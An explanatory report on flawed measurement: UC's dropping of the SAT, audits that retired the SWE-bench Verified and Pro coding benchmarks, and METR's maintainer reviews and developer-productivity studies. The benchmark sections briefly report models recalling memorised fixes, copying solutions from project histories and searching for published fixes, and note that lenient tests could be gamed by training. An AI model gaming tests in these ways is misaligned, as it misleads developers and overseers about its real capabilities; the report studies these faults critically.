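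The working group acknowledged in a footnote that admissions staff had never used the scores "in a robust manner", even when UC required them. Removing them may therefore have changed little about who got in. The scores mattered more for placement. A good score let a student skip the placement exam, so a much smaller share of students probably sat it before 2021. However, the mathematics department has found for more than two decades that the SAT maths score is the best single predictor of placement. The evidence therefore supports using the scores more strongly than it supports the claim that dropping them caused the rise.

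Results across UC are mixed. The task force's two fears did not come true. Retention and four-year graduation reached record levels (93% and 74%), and average first-year grades rose. These outcomes are only partly independent checks, because professors set college grades and their standards can also drift. CalMatters reported that in introductory maths, which accounts for about 5% of first-year enrolments, the share of students who got a D or F or withdrew rose from 13% to 18% after 2021–22. UC has no comparable figures from before it dropped the tests. Kurlaender found that the share of UC entrants from Californian public schools who had taken precalculus or calculus fell from 95% in 2017 to 83% in 2024, a decline that began before the pandemic and the change in admissions.

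### Scores or grades as predictors

Research at highly selective private colleges has found that test scores predict first-year grades better than high school grades do. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) compared admissions records with first-year grades at several of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) for students who entered between 2017 and 2022, except 2020. Among students of the same race, sex and family income, those with an SAT score of 1600 had a first-year GPA 0.43 points higher than those with 1200. According to the Overdeck Family Foundation's summary, the difference between a high school GPA of 4.0 and one of 3.2 predicted a difference of less than 0.1 points.

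Dartmouth College commissioned its own study, *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores* (Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2024), which used records linking applicants to their later results at the college. Dartmouth restored its test requirement within a week of the report. *Response to FairTest's Critique of the Recent Sacerdote et al. Research*, by the National Test Prep Association, a test-preparation trade body with an interest in the matter, cites the research as showing that school grades alone explained 5% of the variation in first-year grades, test scores alone 19.3%, and the two together 19.6%. On these figures, school grades explained almost nothing that test scores didn't, and the two together left about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

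A 2020 study by Allensworth and Clark at the University of Chicago found the opposite. Elaine Allensworth told The Brown Daily Herald (2024) that school GPAs were "stronger and more consistent predictors of college graduation than ACT scores". She said her study followed a general population of high-school students, before any college had selected among them.

Selection can make a good predictor look poor. Let r be the correlation between school grades and later performance among all school leavers, and u the spread of grades among admitted students as a fraction of the full spread. If a college selects on grades alone, the correlation among its own students is

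r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If grades have a correlation of 0.5 with university performance among school leavers in general, and their standard deviation among admitted students is 0.3 times as large, the correlation among admitted students is 0.17. Grades then still explain 25% of the variation in performance among school leavers in general, but only 3% among admitted students.

This formula covers only correlations. Under the same assumptions the slope of the line would stay the same, so the formula doesn't explain why 0.8 points of school GPA made so little difference to college grades in the selective-college study. Selection can also flatten the slope, because a college that admits someone with a 3.2 has usually seen some other strength, which may also raise the student's college grades. But the same is true of someone admitted with an SAT score of 1200, so selection probably isn't the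 whole explanation. Differences in grading standards between schools probably contribute too.

The studies also predicted different outcomes, first-year grades in some and graduation in others. First-year grades depend heavily on what students already know when they arrive, whereas graduating requires attending and handing in work for years, which is closer to what earns good grades in school. A college choosing between applicants with nearly perfect grades has good reason to look at test scores, but school grades may be better for predicting which of a city's school leavers will finish a degree.

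### Whether judgement is fairer

Test scores rise with family income, but this alone doesn't show that the tests understate what poorer students can do. If the tests did, poorer students would get better college grades than richer students with the same scores, and Friedman and colleagues found no such pattern at the selective colleges. Friedman told the regents that the test is like a thermometer, and that colleges should treat the fever instead of blaming the thermometer. Rothstein objected that much of what the SAT measures is family background, and that a university can help less prepared students instead of keeping them out. Both positions can fit the data, because a poor education can lower both a student's SAT score and their college grades.

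Family income also affects the evidence that remains when a college ignores scores. The Dartmouth researchers found that counsellors' recommendations and admissions officers' non-academic ratings favoured higher-income applicants, according to BestColleges' *Why Dartmouth College Is Requiring ACT and SAT Scores Again*. Kim Wilcox, a former chancellor of UC Riverside, told CalMatters that rich children score higher on every measure, and that given a set of biased measures, he would rather have more than fewer. Adding measures would not remove the bias they share. In a May 2026 letter, UC professors argued that essays and grades are not reliable enough evidence of preparation now that applicants have AI, Daily Bruin (2026) reported.

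Test-optional admissions also require applicants to guess how admissions staff will judge their score. Dartmouth's staff compared scores with the norms at each applicant's school, so a 1400 from a school in a poor area counted for more than a 1400 from a school in a rich one (WBUR, 2024). Some applicants, especially poorer ones, withheld scores that looked low by Dartmouth's standards but would have helped them. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) concludes that the policy did most harm to high achievers from disadvantaged backgrounds.

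The vague criteria that Haig recommended put the applicants who knew the least about how selective colleges work at a disadvantage, because they were worse at guessing what the criteria were. The evidence comes from one college whose staff read scores in context. A college that ranked applicants by raw score would have given the same students less reason to send their scores.

Rothstein, however, noted that UC's admitted students became more diverse after it dropped the SAT, and inferred that readers had not fully adjusted for the test's biases before. That is possible, but the greater diversity may also reflect an 18% rise in the number of Californian applicants between 2020 and 2024, and state-funded efforts to bring in more students from high-need schools.

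People also disagree about whether universities should select applicants by predicted grades. UC San Diego's working group worried that admitting badly prepared students sets them up to fail, and found that few if any students who started in Math 2 had completed an engineering degree, although very few had tried. Zachary Bleemer, a Princeton economist who studies UC admissions, argues in Chalkbeat's *What the internet backlash over remedial math at UC San Diego misses* (2025) that such students gain nothing from being pushed into a less selective university. If he is right, a test could predict grades perfectly and still not identify the applicants who would benefit most from a place.

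### The position in late 2026

All eight Ivy League universities have restored a test requirement or announced plans to. MIT, Stanford, Caltech and the University of Texas have also brought the tests back, while the University of Southern California is still test-optional but is reviewing its policy. These universities are a small minority. Inside Higher Ed's *UCSD Can Live Without the SAT* (2026) put the number of test-optional or test-free colleges at more than 2,000.

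More than 3,000 UC professors have signed open letters asking for the tests back, and one regent who voted to drop them has said he may have made a mistake. A faculty committee is due to report by 12 February 2027, and the Academic Senate is due to make a recommendation to the regents by June. Applicants in autumn 2026 and autumn 2027 will not have to send scores, and UC has not decided about 2028. The College Board, which runs the SAT, has offered to pay for the test at every Californian high school for two years if UC requires it again. The College Board's SAT revenue fell from $403.6 million in 2019 to about $296 million in 2024.

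The committee will have limited evidence from UC's own recent students. Applicants can still send scores after they apply, for course placement, but many don't. Opponents of the tests have warned that UC has little data on how scores relate to how well prepared its current students are, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC abruptly suspends plan to reconsider SAT in admissions* (2026).

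## A coding benchmark retired, and its replacement retired in turn

AI developers began to drop the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because its scores no longer reflected programming ability. By contrast, when UC's regents dropped the SAT, their own professors thought the scores were still informative. OpenAI had helped to build SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026 it advised developers to stop using the benchmark and report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead, and in July it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Between those two announcements, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which software maintainers judged whether they would accept code that had passed the tests.

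### How SWE-bench scores a model

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report bugs in public posts called issues. A programmer answers an issue by writing a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and submitting it as a pull request (PR). The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, then merge the patch or ask for changes.

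For each task, the benchmark restores a project to its state before the maintainers merged a patch. The model gets this old code and the text of the issue, and writes a patch. A program applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the human programmer's fix is in place. The second set passes both before and after that fix, so a failure there means the model's patch broke something that used to work. The model solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both sets, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

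The programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, but other fixes can be just as good. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a setting called "copy" did nothing. The hidden test requires the code to warn that the setting is out of use, in the exact wording from a discussion the model can't read. A model that made the setting work instead would fail.

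A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it open files and run commands. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that a custom scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2% under the same scoring rule.

### What human screening added

In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark for unfairness. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or flagged another serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. Unfair tests were the most common problem, affecting 61.1% of tasks, and 38.3% had issues that were too vague.

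OpenAI acknowledged that the rule would also throw out some good tasks, but accepted this to have more confidence in the rest. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model's score rose from 16% to 33.2% with the best open-source scaffold. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening probably removed some nearly impossible tasks.

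The accuracy of the scores mattered for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI used SWE-bench as one measure of whether a model could act autonomously to a dangerous degree. Tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

### Tests that rejected correct work

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and a further team checked every flaw they reported.

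The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one case, they import a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the issue, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests check for all three faults that the original patch fixed.

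The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the best model's 80.9%.

Brand and Denain had reached a lower figure in June 2025. They reviewed 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5–10% of the whole set was flawed. They said they had been deliberately strict. The two reviews used different samples, but the reviewers also seem to have disagreed about how much a programmer should be able to work out from the surrounding code. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still cites the 5–10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

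Each of the 82 problems that OpenAI found flawed had passed review by three developers in 2024, so the audit overturned one set of expert judgements with another. The later reviewers had an advantage because they knew from o3's failures where to look.

### Solutions from memory

The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark over up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. The three were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

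Memory can also help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The flawed tests therefore partly measured what a model had seen in training.

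OpenAI published examples of memorisation but did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so the audit does not show how much contamination inflated any model's score. OpenAI had already warned in 2024 that models were likely to have trained on the tasks, which came from public websites.

### Three in ten tasks in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had introduced the previous September in *SWE-Bench Pro*. It had 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and some of the problems could take a professional days. Scale AI had tried to avoid the earlier benchmark's faults. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and people rewrote the problem descriptions and checked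 the tests. The Center for AI Safety put results from the benchmark on its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation.

The audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The engineers' reasons overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

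Some faults were the same as before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. But OpenAI also found tests that passed incomplete work. The engineers marked this as the main fault in 9.4% of all public tasks, and the agents marked it in 4.1%.

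Even the higher figure is probably too low. The audit relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that passes bad work produces no failure to investigate. The engineers also saw only the tasks that the filter had picked. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited 100 tasks chosen at random and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

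Strict and lenient tests push a score in opposite directions, so the total can look about right even when many individual results are wrong. Suppose a model writes acceptable patches for 60 of 100 tasks. If strict tests reject 10 of these and lenient tests pass 15 of the other 40, the model scores 65%, but 25 of the results are wrong. A developer could then raise the score by training the model to pass the lenient tests, without the model writing any more acceptable patches.

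### OpenAI's interest in the audits

OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, and Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. Dropping SWE-bench Pro also helped OpenAI in at least one ranking. In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. The Decoder reported that Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 after the change, and that it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

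Artificial Analysis made the change a month before OpenAI's post and for a different reason. Some models had copied the correct solution from a project's record of past changes instead of working it out. OpenAI also published evidence against its own model when it described what GPT-5.2 had memorised. The tasks in both audits are public, so anyone who doubts that a particular test is unfair can read it. OpenAI's commercial interest is a better reason to question which benchmarks it chose to audit, and when, than to reject the faults it found.

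### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) looked at patches that had passed, whereas the February audit looked at problems that a model had failed. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models (four of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5) and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from people, though they may have recognised some. The maintainers used their usual code review website, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

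The maintainers did not have the automatic checks they usually run, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, though a project would normally expect a programmer to supply them. That made the review more lenient than a real one would have been.

After a correction for noise, the rate at which maintainers would merge a model's patches was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the model's automated score (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code in the project or, in the maintainers' view, did not fix the problem.

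The tests can't detect bad style, so those rejections show that SWE-bench measures only part of what a maintainer wants. A patch that passes without fixing the problem shows that the tests can also miss what they were meant to check. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more of these false passes.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are short and similar in length.

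### Correcting for reviewers' noise

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged every one. METR treated this 68% rate as a measure of noise and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate is 34/68, or 50%. Without the correction, the average gap between the models' test pass rates and their maintainer acceptance rates would be 34.9 percentage points.

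Dividing in this way assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Let m be the share of patches that really are good enough to merge, a the chance that a reviewer accepts a good patch, and b the chance that a reviewer accepts a bad one. The observed acceptance rate is then

A = am + b(1 − m)

and solving for m gives

m = (A − b) / (a − b)

METR sets a to 0.68 and b to 0. If b were 0.1, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good enough, instead of 50%. Ignoring wrongly accepted patches therefore favours the models.

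The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. By the usual formula for a proportion, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected rate in the example from 62% down to 42%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The baseline may also reflect more than noise, since a project's standards can change after it merges a patch.

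The maintainers also rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that they disagreed with the original decisions mostly over finishing touches. METR found a similar gap when it repeated its analysis counting any patch rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable as acceptable.

METR notes that the models had one attempt each and could not revise their patches after feedback, whereas human programmers usually can. The study therefore compared the models' first drafts with finished human patches that had already been through review. METR does not claim the gap shows that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. It concludes that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues unaided.

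METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. This result and OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed problems can both be true, because OpenAI asked whether a test would reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether these particular patches were correct. A model can write a bad patch for a problem that also has an unfair test. METR's sample was also small and not random.

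### An earlier comparison

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) had reported a smaller comparison of automated tests ("algorithmic" evaluation) with a person's review of the whole piece of work ("holistic" evaluation). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

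The table shows the percentage of attempts with each kind of fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100 | 25 |
| Too few tests written | 91 | 100 |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89 | 75 |
| Formatting errors | 73 | 75 |
| Other problems of code quality | 64 | 50 |

Apart from the first row, the attempts that passed had about as many faults as those that failed. In one task, the model had to write a function that splits text without cutting an emoji in half. Its code worked as well as the human version, but it was wordier and didn't use an existing function that did part of the job. The model's tests and documentation were also inadequate. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix all this. The estimates for the four attempts that passed averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the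 1.3 hours that the original programmers averaged on tasks in the study.

Four attempts are too few to establish how often passing code is ready to merge. If half of all passing patches were ready, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in sixteen. The reviewers also compared the model's work with a human solution, which could make any difference look like a fault. In another task, the model's function skipped gaps in a list and the human version did not, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the issue which was right. The 2026 study addressed some of these weaknesses by using real maintainers, hiding who wrote each patch and including human work for comparison.

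### What the maintainers' judgement cost

The maintainers found faults that the tests could not, but a study like METR's is hard to repeat or extend. Researchers can run an automated grader on every new model, whereas METR would have to go back to the maintainers to add any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025. METR would also need maintainers from nine more projects and about five times as much reviewing to cover all 500 tasks for the same five models.

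With only four reviewers, one person's standards can also strongly affect the results. The gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, METR can't tell whether the models did worse work there or the reviewer was stricter. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so the study doesn't directly measure how often maintainers agree.

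The sample was also too small to settle whether the tests were becoming a worse guide over time, as one would expect of a proxy under pressure. Measured by the maintainers' decisions, the models improved by 9.6 points a year less than they did on the tests, which would suggest such a decline if the estimate were reliable. But the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the evidence weak.

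METR warns that maintainers' standards may also change as AI systems write and review more of the code in open-source projects. If a later study found a smaller gap, the models might have improved, or the maintainers might have become used to the models' style.

### The tests in use by late 2026

In July, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, but it did not recommend an existing one. In February, it had already pointed to GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade professional work. Several newer coding tests follow part of this advice and build more expert judgement into their scoring.

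In one part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of three benchmarks, models answer software engineers' questions about how a large program works, and their answers are graded against a rubric, or list of criteria. The best models met every criterion on about 30% of the questions. A rubric doesn't stop models from looking up answers. In July 2026 Scale Labs changed another part of the set, in which models write tests, because recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had started to search for the published fixes.

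*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is an attempt to build a maintainer's judgement into an automated grader. Engineers wrote 100 tasks, each with its own weighted criteria, some of which are mandatory because a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. Each grader must give the reference solution full marks and unchanged code zero. For nearly half the tasks, it must also correctly classify other patches, including alternative solutions, lazy ones and ones designed to fool it. These checks test for both kinds of error that the audits found in the older benchmarks. But the graders can apply only the objections that the engineers anticipated, while METR's maintainers could object to anything they saw.

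In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on these tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was well behind at 46.5%. In September, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which uses private code licensed from companies, had ranked Fable 5.1 first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Real-SWE has only ten tasks and tested the models in different scaffolds, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but a buyer choosing between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would pick a different model depending on which benchmark they used.

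Both tests try to prevent contamination by keeping material private. Pigott released 24 tasks and held back the other 76. This makes it harder for models to memorise the solutions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most of the graders the way OpenAI and the LessWrong author checked the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

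## A productivity trial that could no longer be run

Faults and leaks in the tasks spoiled the SWE-bench tests. METR had a different problem with its randomised trials of how much time AI saves software developers, because too few people were willing to take part. The first trial, in 2025, produced a clear and surprising result. When METR ran a second trial with newer tools, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR no longer trusted the results. It then surveyed people about their own gains, even though the first trial had shown how wrong such estimates can be.

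### Assigning tasks by coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

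On tasks that the coin flip assigned to the AI condition, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the remaining tasks, which served as the control, they could not use generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Choosing the tasks before randomly assigning them made the result harder to inflate. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, but AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. It may write longer code for the same job, or developers may split one change into several. METR measured the time a developer took to finish a task, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Developers reported this time themselves, but using the length of their screen recordings instead gave almost the same result.

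### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

The developers completed 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

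The 19% figure depends partly on the developers' own forecasts. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. METR adjusted for this.

Becker and colleagues suggest that AI was of little help to people who knew their projects so well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and in the recordings they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might still save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

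It is less clear why the developers felt faster. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, told IBM the study does not fully answer this question. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. They also never did the same task both with and without AI, and the exit survey asked for a single figure covering all their work.

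The developers were better at judging how tasks compared with each other. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. The groups of tasks in this comparison were small, so the evidence is only suggestive. Like the English teachers who graded pupils in 2020, the developers were too optimistic overall but seem to have ranked cases in roughly the right order.

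### Developers who would not work without AI

After the first trial, one developer said they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. This objection became common in the second trial, which began in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a series of programming steps on their own. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable.

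METR (2026) released data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table shows how AI changed the time tasks took.

| Developers | Change in time with AI (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Second trial, returning | −18 | −38 to +9 |
| Second trial, new | −4 | −15 to +9 |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how quickly the observed developers completed their tasks. But METR thinks the results probably understate the time saved, because the trial was missing the developers and tasks that AI seemed to help most. More developers than before declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work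 that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had submitted if the coin flip meant doing them without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Agents also made time hard to record, because a developer could start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran.

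Other accounts simplified the result in opposite directions. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) criticised posts that presented the result as an 18% productivity boost. That figure came only from the ten returning developers, and METR had warned against relying on it. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate. METR did collect data, but from a group that had become less representative.

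### Ten tasks, three withheld

Withholding tasks can bias a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, they would take 110, 105, 100, 95, 90, 85, 80, 60, 45 and 30 minutes. The average is 80 minutes, so AI saves 20% of the time. The developer withholds the last three tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. The other seven average 95 minutes with AI, so a trial of those seven would on average find a saving of only 5%.

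The coin flip cannot correct this because it only divides the tasks the developer submitted. Recruiting more developers who behaved the same way would not help either.

The bias would be larger if the withheld tasks were also long. If those three took 300 minutes each by hand and AI saved the same proportion of the time, the ten tasks would take 1,600 minutes without AI and 1,070 with it. The true saving would be 33%, but the trial would still show 5%.

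Withholding tasks has this effect only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. If their guesses were no better than chance, the three withheld tasks would on average be like the others, and the trial would still show a saving of about 20%. The forecasts in the first trial suggest that developers can tell to some extent, which supports METR's view that the second trial understated the gain. METR also thinks the bias is limited because the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. But in the example, withholding three of the ten tasks hid most of the saving.

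Other problems could have biased the result the opposite way. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If the work done with AI was worse, some of the time saved came from doing lower-quality work.

A developer's refusal to work without AI is also weak evidence that AI makes them faster. In the first trial, most developers chose to keep using a tool that had slowed them down on average. People may reasonably prefer easier work even when it takes just as long.

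### Asking 349 people instead

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them how much AI had increased their speed and, in three different ways, how much it had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. AI developers have asked their own staff similar questions when assessing a model's risks.

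Two of the value questions should have produced about the same answer. One asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the other asked what fraction of the value would have remained without it. METR was surprised that the answers differed noticeably. Answers across the value questions were moderately correlated, which suggests some reliability but is much weaker evidence of validity.

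The survey's respondents may also have had unusual views about AI, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff and their contacts responded at much higher rates. Even if everyone answered accurately, a trial that lost the keenest AI users would give different results from a survey that attracted them.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial and had corrected their estimates. But they may have corrected too far, or their work may offer fewer opportunities to benefit from AI. The survey has no independent measure of anyone's productivity, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

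METR looked more closely at the seven respondents who had claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. It could examine public output from only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions of what AI had done didn't fit its own sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to assess the last two. This check covered only the most extreme claims, so it doesn't show how far the typical respondent overestimated.

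METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. OpenAI later asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports median answers of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades were hypothetical, so respondents could give large answers without losing anything. METR suggests that in a future survey, some respondents could face a known probability of actually losing access for a month.

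### Why people can gain more speed than value

The survey separated speed from value because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity but now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

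With AI, the engineer could do the old day's work in six hours instead of eight, which is 1.33 times as fast. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours instead of eight, so by that measure the engineer is 1.5 times as fast. The gain in value is a separate quantity that depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, or 1.41 times.

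Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the general rule:

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

The three figures can differ widely. In METR's example, they become 1.67, 2.24 and 3 if AI cuts the time per pull request from five hours to one. A worker in that position could truthfully report being three times as fast while producing a little over twice as much value.

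The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic has worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the value of their work has barely changed.

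The rule assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The developers in the first trial did not know this, and METR acknowledges that such mistakes can reverse the order.

The same distinction affects how to interpret the second trial. Some of the tasks developers withheld may have been ones they would never have done by hand. Including those tasks would have increased the measured time saving but might have made the trial a worse guide to value.

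### How far to discount a self-report

METR says the first trial is the only study it knows of that compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure. The developers' estimates were off by 39 percentage points and in the wrong direction. This error is a strong reason not to accept the survey's figures as they stand, but it can't be used to correct them reliably.

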